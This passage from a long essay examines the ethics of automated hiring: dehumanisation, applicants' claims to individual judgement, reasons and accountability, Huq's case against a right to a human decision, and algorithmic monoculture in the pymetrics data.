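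One answer is that expressing an attitude has value only if the attitude is acceptable, so prejudiced choices have no representative value. A thoughtful present is valuable because it expresses affection, and a present chosen out of spite lacks that value. This answer is better than saying that prejudiced choices have representative value but the harm of discrimination outweighs it, which has the odd result that a racist manager loses something worth having when the law restrains him.

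The second answer makes the account more defensible but harder for employers to use. They would need to know which attitudes a manager's choice expresses, and even the manager may not know. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals' stated preferences about applicants' nationality influenced their decisions whatever software they had. The friend's case suggests that a conscientious manager who knew of his bias would let somebody else decide, but most biased managers will not recognise their bias.

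An employer could instead limit the grounds on which managers may choose. A manager who can explain why one portfolio suits the studio better than another is judging the work, and can defend that judgement to the rejected applicant. "I just liked him" also expresses the manager's taste, but a rejected applicant has no reason to respect it.

### Taking people out of hiring

The other argument concerns applicants more directly. Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, begin with a 2019 survey of 484 HR professionals. The most common ethical concern was the "dehumanization of the recruitment process", rather than bias. The survey report did little to explain what respondents meant by this.

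Scholars who study dehumanisation usually use the word to mean regarding other people as less than human, as the Nazis regarded Jews. Fritts and Cabrera think it implausible that HR staff had this in mind, and offensive to compare hiring software with it. The word can also mean removing people from an activity in which everyone took their presence for granted. Writers on drone warfare use it in this sense to describe the removal of soldiers from the battlefield.

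"Dehumanising" can mean regarding people as less than human, which is always wrong, or removing them from an activity, which often isn't. Nobody has a moral objection to a robot that vacuums the floor, for example. Hiring software clearly dehumanises recruitment in the second sense, so Fritts and Cabrera still have to explain why that is wrong.

Fritts and Cabrera start from an idea in a 1975 article on privacy by the philosopher James Rachels. He argued that how people behave toward each other, and what they may appropriately know about each other, partly define the kind of relationship they have. A man may be playful with his children and businesslike with his employees. An employer may ask an applicant about her last job but not about her marriage, while a close friend may ask about both. By this test, applicants and employers have a genuine relationship with its own norms, even if it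 lasts only a few weeks. Fritts and Cabrera add that if companies have obligations to everyone their actions affect, as is widely held, employers should care about this relationship as well as about profit. Most applicants do not get the job, so this short relationship is the only one most of them will ever have with the employer.

Rachels's test establishes that a relationship exists, but not that a person has to handle the employer's side of it. A bank and its customers also have norms about what each may ask of the other, and many customers deal almost entirely with the bank's software. Fritts and Cabrera therefore need a further reason to think that using software in hiring damages the relationship.

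### Artificial values

This reason comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's criticism of Twitter. People ordinarily want many things from a conversation, such as to learn something, comfort a friend or be liked, and they often cannot tell how much each matters. Twitter counts likes, retweets and followers, which gives users a simple score to pursue. Nguyen calls values artificial when somebody else supplies them as part of a structure like a game. These values are much clearer than those of ordinary life. A player of noughts and crosses, for example, never wonders how important it is to get three in a row. This clarity makes games enjoyable and does no harm in an app that encourages exercise. Nguyen objects to Twitter because its artificial values replace values that ought to remain complicated.

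Fritts and Cabrera argue that recruitment algorithms do the same to hiring. A programmer supplies the algorithm's values, and the algorithm applies them with a precision that human values lack. An employer that had to rank Ada and Ben by combining their two predictions would need a rule such as "one rating point is worth 23 months of service". A manager who cared about both talent and loyalty might never state such a rule and might weigh the two qualities differently in different people.

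Fritts and Cabrera illustrate the loss with a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. While she waits, she learns that the judges are going home and that a highly advanced system will assess film of her dancing, along with millions of other pieces of data. They give two reasons for her dismay. She has spent her life learning to move people and doubts that she can communicate as well with a program. Even if she gets the place, winning it may feel hollow, because her dancing moved nobody and the system only rated her measurements well against other people's.

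Her second reason would apply even if the system were perfectly accurate. It is persuasive for ballet, where the purpose of the job is to move an audience and the judges are in effect an early audience. Fritts and Cabrera say that other jobs differ from this only in degree. That may be so, but the difference could be very large, since an applicant for a data entry job probably does not hope to move anyone with her work.

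It is also unclear what makes a value artificial. Burgess scored prisoners with pencil-and-paper addition, and an interviewer who follows a marking scheme applies clear values that somebody else has supplied. If such values are the problem, structured interviews and public examinations share it, even when people do all the marking. A large language model that rates CVs, however, may have no explicit, readable weights. Its scores look precise, but how it balances an applicant's qualities is as opaque as how the judges weigh them. The argument therefore counts more clearly against fixed scoring than against software.

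The argument has more force when applied to the people who use the scores. The HR managers at MultiCo who judged their own assessors against the pilot's profile of a top performer had begun to treat the measure as the definition of a good employee. Their case is much closer to Nguyen's worry about Twitter users, who start with ordinary reasons for talking to people and end up wanting retweets. It also suggests that keeping a person in the process is no protection if that person has adopted the algorithm's criteria as their own.

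Fritts and Cabrera acknowledge that human judgement has a serious drawback. They imagine the dancer giving the same performance to judges who have each had a recent bad experience with somebody who looked like her. Without realising it, these judges are less open to her dancing, and they turn her down. The capacity that allows people to be moved by a performance also allows prejudice to affect their decisions, so an employer may be unable to reduce bias without giving up some humanity in hiring. Fritts and Cabrera doubt that any general principle can settle this trade-off and would decide it company by company and job by job.

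### What applicants prefer

Surveys can partly show whether real applicants share the dancer's feelings. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The descriptions varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and what safeguards it offered. The table shows how much some of these features raised the chance that a respondent would choose a system.

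| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

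Respondents valued having a human decide about as much as a large improvement in accuracy, but they may have wanted a person to correct mistakes rather than valuing human involvement for its own sake. To test this, Wang and colleagues checked whether each safeguard became more valuable as the error rate rose. The values of the appeal, the audit and an option to ask for a human from the start stayed nearly constant, within five percentage points. The value of human involvement was not as constant, although the results did not support the error-correction explanation for it either. The lowest error rate in the experiment was 10%, so it did not test whether respondents would want a person alongside a perfect algorithm.

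Preferences also depend on the job and on what applicants think they are good at. Most of Jabarian and Henkel's call-centre applicants picked the AI interviewer when given the choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes this kind of choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. If so, some of these applicants believe they communicate better with software, which is the opposite of what the dancer believes.

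Others have made a complaint similar to her second one. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), an interview study, job seekers said that instant algorithmic rejection was dehumanising and undermined their sense of professional worth. One objected to being filtered out "before you could even get to a human". They also thought the software dismissed whole careers over missing keywords, so they were objecting partly to bad decisions and might have felt differently about accurate ones.

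These interviews create a problem for Fritts and Cabrera's suggested compromise of limiting algorithms to the screening stage. Most applicants are rejected at screening, and these job seekers found that stage dehumanising. The compromise preserves a human relationship with the finalists, a small minority of the people whose relationship with the employer Fritts and Cabrera set out to protect. An employer that took their argument seriously would have to think at least as much about the people it rejects early as about its finalists.

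### Human rights and control of the final decision

Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz start from human rights instead and reach a more permissive conclusion. They argue that AI recruiting does not inherently conflict with those rights. They consider validity, autonomy, non-discrimination, privacy and transparency, and in each area they find problems that employers can avoid. For example, Amazon's tool discriminated against women, but developers can test for such bias and correct it, so the discrimination was not inherent to using AI.

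Their discussion of autonomy bears most directly on the two arguments for human choice. They argue that applicants always depend on somebody else's decision and have no more control over a recruiter than over a program. Human interviewers are also not always good listeners, and some applicants may feel less embarrassed telling software about personal experiences. This is a good reply to the claim that automation takes control away from applicants, but it does not address the objection of the dancer, who never expected to control the result and wanted a person to appreciate her dancing.

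Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz distinguish two standards of autonomy for recruiters. The first is control of every step, and AI recruiting may conflict with it because software that analyses or ranks applicants has already taken over some of the steps. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz consider this standard highly restrictive, and few employers could meet it even without AI, since recruiters already apply requirements that somebody else has set. The second is control of the final decision, which AI recruiting need not conflict with. Recruiters have this "end control" if they understand the reasons behind the software's results and can overrule it, or if they understand those reasons and use the software only for recommendations, deciding themselves who gets an offer.

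End control also fits what Bhargava and Assadi want to preserve, as long as the person who has it belongs to the organisation. A manager can choose a colleague without reading every application, just as someone can choose a present from what a shop happens to stock.

Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz are less decisive about dehumanisation. They accept that AI may dehumanise recruitment, but point out that employers with thousands of applications already struggle to treat people as individuals. They think the general objection applies to any technology that reduces human contact, and is too fundamental for them to resolve. Yet they recommend personal interaction between recruiters and applicants to counteract dehumanisation, and say that a human should always make the hiring decision. They evidently think something here is worth protecting, even if losing it violates nobody's rights. This is compatible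 with both of the other arguments, since Bhargava and Assadi claim only a reason that others can outweigh, and Fritts and Cabrera call dehumanised hiring ethically suspect without saying that it is always wrong.

Letting people make the final decision does not help the 900 applicants out of 1,000 whom the software rejects before anyone reads their files. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz propose that a person re-examine a random selection of these rejections. Some of the 900 would then get a human decision, but the rest would still be rejected on a score alone.

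## What an applicant is owed: individual judgement, reasons and someone who answers

Re-examining a random selection of rejections would give only a few of the 900 rejected applicants a human reader. Applicants may think they are entitled to more. Three claims recur in writing on automated decisions: that the employer should judge each applicant as an individual, that it should give reasons the applicant can dispute, and that a person should answer for the result. Unlike a manager's interest in choosing colleagues, these claims belong to the people whom a wrong rejection harms.

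### Being judged as an individual

Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, imagines employers who expect women to resign from senior posts earlier than men and therefore hesitate to hire them. An ambitious young woman who has never thought of leaving could reasonably object that they are judging her by her group. Applied to software, her objection becomes an argument for human decision-making:

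1. An employer should decide each application on that applicant's own merits.
2. A model that has learned from past applicants can only generalise from them.
3. A person can consider an applicant's case in its own right.
4. Therefore, a person should decide.

Binns (2022) defends a version of this argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He defines individual justice as the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) sees a similar conflict in courts that use predictive algorithms. She argues that the law has traditionally tried to evaluate the particular person carefully, whereas an algorithm's authority comes from facts about populations.

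The third premise is the weak one, because people generalise too. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, whether as a hunch or as data mining. Even evidence that seems entirely personal usually depends on generalisation. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss the inference that two people are a couple because one calls the other "sweetie". This inference is good only because people who use such words are usually in a relationship. A recruiter who concludes that an applicant is conscientious because she arrived with notes is likewise relying on what people who bring notes are usually like.

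In *We Are All Different* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating someone as an individual as taking into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Hinsch likewise attributes the unfairness to how little the employer knows about the young woman, since being a woman is only one of many facts about her. By this standard, a model that uses 50 relevant facts may treat her more as an individual than a recruiter who remembers five.

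Fairness must require more than this definition, however. If women really did leave earlier on average, an applicant's sex would be relevant and available information, so by this definition an employer that ignored it would be treating her less as an individual. American discrimination law also requires individual treatment, but Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, explains that this requirement includes a rule against drawing inferences about people from their membership of protected groups. He traces that rule to respect for their autonomy. A model that becomes more accurate by drawing such inferences does not meet the requirement.

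Two imaginary applicants show when a person can add something to a program's assessment. Clara, an accountant, spent 18 months having treatment for cancer and has since recovered. In the employer's records, 30% of past hires with a gap of more than a year left within 12 months, compared with 20% of other hires, so the program lowers her score. A recruiter who noticed an unexplained gap might well do the same. But if past hires who had recovered from an illness left at the usual rate of 20%, a program given the reasons for gaps would stop penalising Clara and everyone else in her position. A better model therefore seems to be enough to solve the problem in her case.

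But Clara would have to reveal her medical history to benefit from it. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz argue that the right to privacy lets applicants withhold information that employers could use to discriminate, such as a pregnancy. The demand to consider all relevant information therefore conflicts with privacy, whether a person or a program assesses the applicant. The employer could avoid the conflict by setting the program to ignore gaps. The assessment would be a little less accurate, but the employer would judge Clara on her accountancy without learning about her illness. Someone would have to change the rule to do this, but wouldn't need to review her file.

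Daniel is harder to help by changing the model. He stammers, and the employer's video assessment treats long pauses as a sign that an applicant communicates poorly. Collecting more data from the recording would repeat the mistake. Adding his stammer to the model's inputs would help little if hardly anyone in its training data stammered, because it could not have learned to tell good analysts who stammer from bad ones. He needs a different test, such as a written exercise, and somebody has to work out which test would reveal the ability the employer cares about.

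Daniel's case supports a more modest version of Binns's claim. People cannot avoid generalising, but they can recognise when a generalisation doesn't apply and accept a reason that didn't come up in any earlier case. An interviewer may still mistake a stammer for nerves, so Daniel is better off with a person only if that person listens to his explanation and can change the test.

How much evidence an employer needs about the particular person also depends on what it is deciding. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at the laptop and someone who only knows the odds can both believe the screen is blue. But if the screen had been another colour, only the person who looked would have believed otherwise. Huq thinks knowing the odds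 is good enough for predictions but less suitable for holding people responsible for what they have done, because a penalty that does not depend on a person's conduct cannot deter anyone.

Most hiring scores are predictions, so this distinction mostly supports using software. An exception is a testing platform that accuses an applicant of cheating because most people with her pattern of answers cheat. An honest applicant with the same pattern would get the same accusation, and she has a strong claim to have somebody look at what she actually did.

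### How fair applicants think it is

People who imagine applying for a job share the worry that software will overlook what is particular to them. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, reports four experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read a job advertisement, learned who would screen the CVs, and rated the fairness of the process from 0 to 10. Each experiment had between 249 and 282 participants after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks.

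In the first experiment, participants gave a hiring manager working alone an average of 7.95, a manager assisted by an algorithm 4.97, and an algorithm alone 3.79. Involving a manager closed only about 1.2 points of the 4.2-point gap between the algorithm alone and the manager alone. An employer that adds a reviewer to its software may make the process seem somewhat fairer, but probably not as fair as one without software.

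In the second experiment, participants learned whether they had been shortlisted. Those shortlisted by a person rated the fairness of the process at 7.30. Those shortlisted by an algorithm rated it at 5.11, about the same as those rejected by a person.

Lavanchy and colleagues then asked participants whether the manager or algorithm could identify an applicant's unique characteristics. Doubts about this accounted for 48% of the difference in perceived fairness in one analysis and 31% in a more cautious one. In the last experiment, some participants read that the screener understood the nuances of a CV and drew on the records of existing employees. This description slightly improved the algorithm's rating relative to the manager's, though the effect was statistically uncertain. It made the manager seem less fair, perhaps because people hope a person will do something other than process data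 carefully.

Newman, Fast and Harmon had reported a similar pattern in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), based on four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People judged the same personnel decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They assumed the algorithm reduced people to numbers and left out qualities and circumstances that a person would consider.

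Newer evidence is more mixed. The job seekers Wang and colleagues studied strongly preferred a human decision to one by AI alone, whereas most of Jabarian and Henkel's applicants chose the AI interviewer when given the choice. Real applicants who want an interview soon may have different priorities from people rating a hypothetical process. The technology has also changed. Lavanchy and colleagues suspected that people picture a keyword scanner when they hear that an algorithm will read their CV, and such scanners do miss a great deal.

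These ratings describe what people believe, and people can believe that a fair process is unfair. In the second experiment, participants rated the same process as fairer if they had reached the shortlist. Whether algorithms miss unique qualities is also partly a factual question, and participants had no information with which to check their belief. People can also believe that an unfair process is fair, as when a friendly interviewer who never hires anyone over 50 leaves every applicant feeling well treated.

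The ratings still matter to an employer that wants people to apply. They also matter morally if they reflect a considered objection. If applicants knew that a program was accurate and used all the relevant facts about them, and still objected, their objection could not rest on a mistake about the program. The studies by Newman and Lavanchy do not test whether applicants would still object under those conditions, because the lower ratings came partly from doubts about what the algorithm could take into account.

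### Reasons and a chance to dispute them

Clara cannot object to how the program treats her gap unless she knows that it counted against her. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues from this kind of need in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People depend on institutions that they cannot easily avoid and do not control, so to protect their interests they have to understand the rules well enough to plan around them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls this ability informed self-advocacy and argues that opaque decisions seriously threaten it. Since explanations protect it without burdening others too much, she concludes that people have a right to them. The explanations should cover both how the rules led to the decision and what justifies the rules.

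Most people have to apply for jobs somewhere, which weakens an employer's possible defence that nobody has to apply to it. An applicant whom one employer rejects without explanation is also no better prepared for the next. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz add that employers have much more power than applicants, which some scholars think gives applicants a right to the truth, including honest assessments and updates on where they stand.

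Software can sometimes explain a decision very well. The model that predicted Ada would stay only ten months counted her four recent employers and her 70-minute commute against her. If the employer interviews only people with a predicted stay of at least 20 months, it could tell her that she would have qualified with a 20-minute commute, or with one recent employer instead of four. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes changes to the facts that would have changed the result.

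Ada can use that information. She might say that she plans to move closer, or that three of her four jobs were fixed-term contracts that she completed. She can also question the rule, for example by asking why someone who finishes every contract should count as likely to leave.

A recruiter would probably tell her something vaguer, and it might not be true. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess candidates for police chief. Some read about a streetwise man and an educated woman, others about an educated man and a streetwise woman. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the man had. This gave them a respectable reason for preferring him, which they may have believed, although his sex had influenced which reason they chose. Participants who committed to criteria before learning the candidate's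 sex did not discriminate in this way.

Huq therefore rejects the idea that people are easier to understand than machines. He argues that other people's minds are also black boxes, and that the law has had to develop elaborate methods for testing what people say about themselves. Investigators can examine a program by rerunning it with one detail changed or by building a simpler model that approximates it. But the simpler model can be wrong about a particular applicant, and the explanation a language model generates for its own score may be no more connected to how the score arose than the participants' reasons were to their preference.

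So a recruiter's stated reasons are not generally truer than a model's explanation. For a simple formula like Ada's, the explanation is the calculation itself, and no recruiter can explain a decision that accurately. For a complicated model, the comparison depends on how well somebody has tested the explanation.

A stated reason can be valuable even if it does not describe how the recruiter reached the decision, because the applicant can hold the recruiter to it. Huq cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that giving a reason commits the speaker to a general rule. A recruiter who rejects someone for lacking a forklift licence has to reconsider if the applicant produces one, and has to explain the rejection if someone else without a licence gets the job.

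Software can explain rejections faster than recruiters can, at least in the early stages of hiring. A recruiter would need about 83 hours to write to 999 unsuccessful applicants at five minutes each, while a program can state almost instantly which requirement each applicant missed. Employers may worry that applicants will use the explanations to game the system. This is a serious problem if the program selects for particular phrases, but much less serious if it selects for skills, because an applicant who learns a required skill, such as driving a forklift, becomes better qualified for the job.

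Explaining a decision to an applicant is of little use if nobody can act on the applicant's reply. A program can correct a wrong date and recalculate the score by itself, but it needs a rule from somebody to decide whether completed contracts should count as job-hopping. If applicants are owed reasons, they are therefore also owed a person who can change that rule or make an exception to it, but this does not require a person to make the first decision.

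### A person who answers for the result

Suppose Ada's complaint gets nowhere. The recruiter says that the software rejected her, the HR manager says that the vendor built it, and the vendor says that the employer chose the settings. Each statement is true. Ada might argue as follows:

1. When a decision seriously affects someone, there should be a person who has to explain it, accept criticism and put mistakes right.
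2. Software can do none of this in the relevant sense, because it has no conduct of its own to defend.
3. If software decides, there may be nobody who can answer for the decision.
4. Therefore, a person should decide.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so it may cause harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz raise a similar concern about hiring. Users find it hard to understand why an algorithm made a decision, which makes it hard to trace who is responsible. They connect this problem with an applicant's right to lodge a complaint.

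In hiring, the gap is usually narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the program would reject Ada, but people chose what it predicts, bought it, set the threshold and decided how much to test it. An employer that uses a tool it doesn't understand is responsible for taking that risk. More often, the difficulty is that many people each contributed a little and can blame one another, which also happens in organisations that use no software.

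Putting a person in the process can make this worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it. One case in her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them into thinking that a stuck valve was closed.

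A recruiter who has half an hour to approve 900 automatic rejections, or two seconds for each, is in a similar position. If an applicant later proves that the program discriminated, the employer can say that a trained member of staff approved every decision. But the recruiter had no real chance of noticing the problem, and the manager who allowed half an hour for the task may never come under scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns against assuming that adding a person makes an automated system accountable.

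The best objection to the third claim is that the employer is already answerable in law. It usually cannot escape liability for discrimination by showing that software made the decision, and it has more money than a recruiter to compensate applicants. Liability also gives employers a reason to test their tools. This satisfies much of the claim without anyone having to read Ada's file.

But liability covers only some wrongs. If a program misreads Ada's dates, she may lose a job without anyone having broken the law. Even when rejected applicants have a case, they rarely know enough to bring it, and an employer that settles out of court can compensate them without explaining what happened.

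A named manager could meet the rest of the claim if they knew how the program works, replied to complaints and had the authority to suspend its use. The manager need not have decided Ada's application, just as a hospital director can answer for a failure in a ward without having treated the patient. The argument's conclusion therefore goes further than its premises, which require only that somebody answer for decisions, even those made by another person or a program.

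### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Huq concludes that nothing justifies such a right in general. He writes mainly about governments, but counts hiring among the decisions that machines can plausibly make, because employers make many hiring decisions and have records on which to base predictions.

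Huq begins by asking what the right could mean. People design every algorithm, so a right to some human involvement would achieve nothing. To be meaningful, the right must be to human judgement after the machine has classified someone. He then considers the reasons for adding that judgement.

He argues that accuracy is a poor reason to keep people involved, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people at the tasks both can do. He cites evidence from criminal justice, where several studies found that probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate. The US federal sentencing guidelines were a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and, by some studies, so did racial disparities, so restoring judges' discretion may have done more harm than good.

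Huq also does not accept that people have a general interest in taking part for its own sake. Standing before an official who quickly ranks you can be humiliating, and an impersonal program may be easier to face. He suspects that wanting to deal with a human being is little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations may not share. Some applicants may hope for mercy, but by definition nobody can claim mercy as a right.

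Huq's most original argument is that letting people appeal to a human reviewer can make a system less accurate. He takes the case of Catherine Taylor from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance until a conscientious official discovered the error. Her case seems to support human review, but Huq also imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor", whom the machine has correctly refused but who appeals anyway. The reviewer cannot easily tell the two apart, and those who appeal are likely to be the people with more money, education or confidence, not necessarily those with the best cases. If reviewers wrongly favour enough Elizabeths, the system makes more mistakes than it would without appeals.

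Reviewing cases one at a time may also delay a better remedy. If a program lacks some important fact, Huq would improve its data for everyone instead of correcting decisions only for people who complain. He thinks it matters more whether the system was flawed than whether it made a mistake about Catherine Taylor. Even courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt accept that some convictions will be wrong. He therefore suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the program should not rely on flawed training data and should meet normal industry standards.

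This is a powerful case against requiring a recruiter to redo the program's predictions. It also fits what happened in hiring when managers overruled a job test. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning, but Wilson and colleagues have since found people copying biased recommendations. Their finding supports the concern about automation bias, but it also gives Huq another reason to doubt that human review protects anyone.

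The argument about appeals is weaker in hiring than in criminal justice. Releasing the wrong defendant may lead to a violent crime, whereas a successful appeal against a CV screen leads only to an interview. In the vacancy with 1,000 applicants, six of the 900 whom the program rejected would have done the job very well. Suppose 100 of the 900 appeal, including three of those six, and a recruiter moves 12 of them forward, including two of the three. Two of the 12, or one in six, would then be excellent, which is slightly better than the 14 in 100 on the program's shortlist. The employer would find these two candidates after five hours of reading and 12 interviews. If it has only ten interview slots, though, each successful appeal takes a place from somebody on the shortlist.

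Huq's other point about appeals still holds in this example. Three of the six excellent candidates did not appeal and gained nothing. Correcting the rule that held them back would help all six, though the employer may discover the fault in the rule through the two successful appeals. Huq acknowledges that individual reviews might help to diagnose faults in a system.

The comparison with criminal trials also leaves out how courts treat new evidence. Courts accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people, but they do not use the average accuracy of trials as a reason to refuse new evidence. Similarly, an employer that can easily correct a false record and declines to do so treats the applicant badly, however good its overall results. This supports a right to have factual errors corrected more than a right to a new prediction by a person.

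Letting applicants ask for a human can have drawbacks. Chicago Booth reports on a model in which applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer. If employers treat that choice as information about ability, weaker applicants end up worse off than if interviewers were assigned at random. Applicants might also hesitate to ask for a human reviewer if they thought the employer would hold it against them.

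Huq's argument does not apply to Daniel. Huq accepts that machines should not decide when there is too little historical data, when the data are misleading, or when nobody has a sound measure of the quality being assessed. All three may be true of a video assessment of someone who stammers. Even if the employer's program is very accurate for most applicants, the employer may still owe Daniel a human decision about how to assess him.

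Huq leaves much of the meaning of "well-calibrated" to later work, and an applicant would find a right to a well-calibrated decision hard to use on its own. Ada cannot complain about a badly calibrated program if she does not know that a program scored her, what it measured or whom to ask. Huq's alternative therefore needs reasons and an answerable person as much as the right he rejects does.

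## Why one algorithm used by many employers strengthens the case for varied judges

A program can be as well calibrated as Huq asks and still reject some people who would have done the job well. In a Greenhouse survey cited by IT Brew, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified applicants. If one employer uses the program, the people it wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, and somebody there may notice what it missed. Procedural consistency is a virtue when an employer treats its own applicants alike, but if every employer uses the same program, the same person can be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

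When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

### When an arbitrary rule spreads

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman begin *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) by arguing that an employer with an arbitrary hiring rule does not usually wrong the people it rejects. Suppose a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it serves the manager's own aims badly, so an applicant who objects is in effect telling him to look after his interests better, and he does not owe her that. He would wrong her if he had promised to use other criteria or if the rule concealed racial discrimination, but the wrong would come from the broken promise or the discrimination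 rather than the arbitrariness.

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers apply the same rule. A model can learn accidental patterns from its training data. If the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be poor employees, the model may mark down everyone who went there. If one employer uses the model, a graduate may miss out on one job, but if a hundred use it, she may be shut out of her profession. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks because it does not even help the employers. An accurate rule does help employers, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this benefit always justifies severe exclusion.

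Their complaint is narrower than the demand for individual judgement. On their account, Clara, the accountant with the gap in her CV, would have little to complain about if the next employer was likely to treat the gap differently. Having several vendors does not guarantee different treatment, because vendors that train their models on the same few datasets may reproduce the same accidents.

### Ten applications

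Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of rejection at each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. If they all use the same tool with the same settings, they all reach the same decision, so the chance is 80%. If five share a tool and the other five decide independently, the five that share count as a single judge, so the chance is 0.8⁶, about 26%.

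Sharing a tool can concentrate the same number of interviews on fewer people. If 1,000 such people apply to all ten employers, the employers offer 2,000 interviews either way. About 893 people get at least one interview when the employers decide independently, but only 200 do when the employers make identical decisions, and each of them gets ten.

This calculation assumes that the applicants are equally strong. If half of them instead had a 65% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half 95%, the average would still be 80%, but about 31% of applicants would be rejected by all ten independent employers, because each employer would reject nearly all of the weaker half. A high rate of shared rejection can therefore result from real differences between applicants as well as from shared software.

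### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the study that found an adverse effect on Black applicants in about a tenth of jobs, also measured whether different employers rejected the same applicants. It analysed records from pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, covering about 3.4 million people and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from a random set of other players, then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend.

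The researchers, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, count a missing recommendation as a rejection. They do not know what each employer did with the results, but positions received about 2,400 applications on average, too many for anyone to read.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got none. The researchers estimated the rate expected by chance by calculating how often random applicants, a different one for each of the same positions, would all be rejected. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if each position independently rejected the average share of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four would be rejected from all four.

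Little of this comes from companies using identical models. Pymetrics used 42 models at more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that shared a model. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results. Pymetrics kept those results for 330 days, so if someone played badly, every client she applied to in that time used the same poor results.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast their findings with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers and found that shared rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of shared rejections at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralised assessment. However, Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing, which left employers little to agree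 about, whereas the people who played pymetrics' games presumably differed in ability. The pymetrics study has no measure of how good applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so some of the people who failed everywhere may have been unsuited to every job they applied for.

A simulation shows that one vendor's models can still differ considerably. Of 495 models, at least 52 recommended each of the 939 applicants, though a recommendation meant only that a recruiter might look at the application. When the simulation limited people to a more realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had decided independently.

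The findings on race are less closely tied to monoculture, because an employer that built its own model could produce the same disparities. Overall, 58.3% of applications from white applicants were recommended, compared with 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, but these rates hid the disparities within jobs. Besides the effect on Black applicants, the researchers found an adverse effect on Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse effects had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Most applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect they undercounted the problem. Most of pymetrics' positions did not show these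 disparities. A shared vendor matters here mainly because a fault in its methods can reach many employers.

### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

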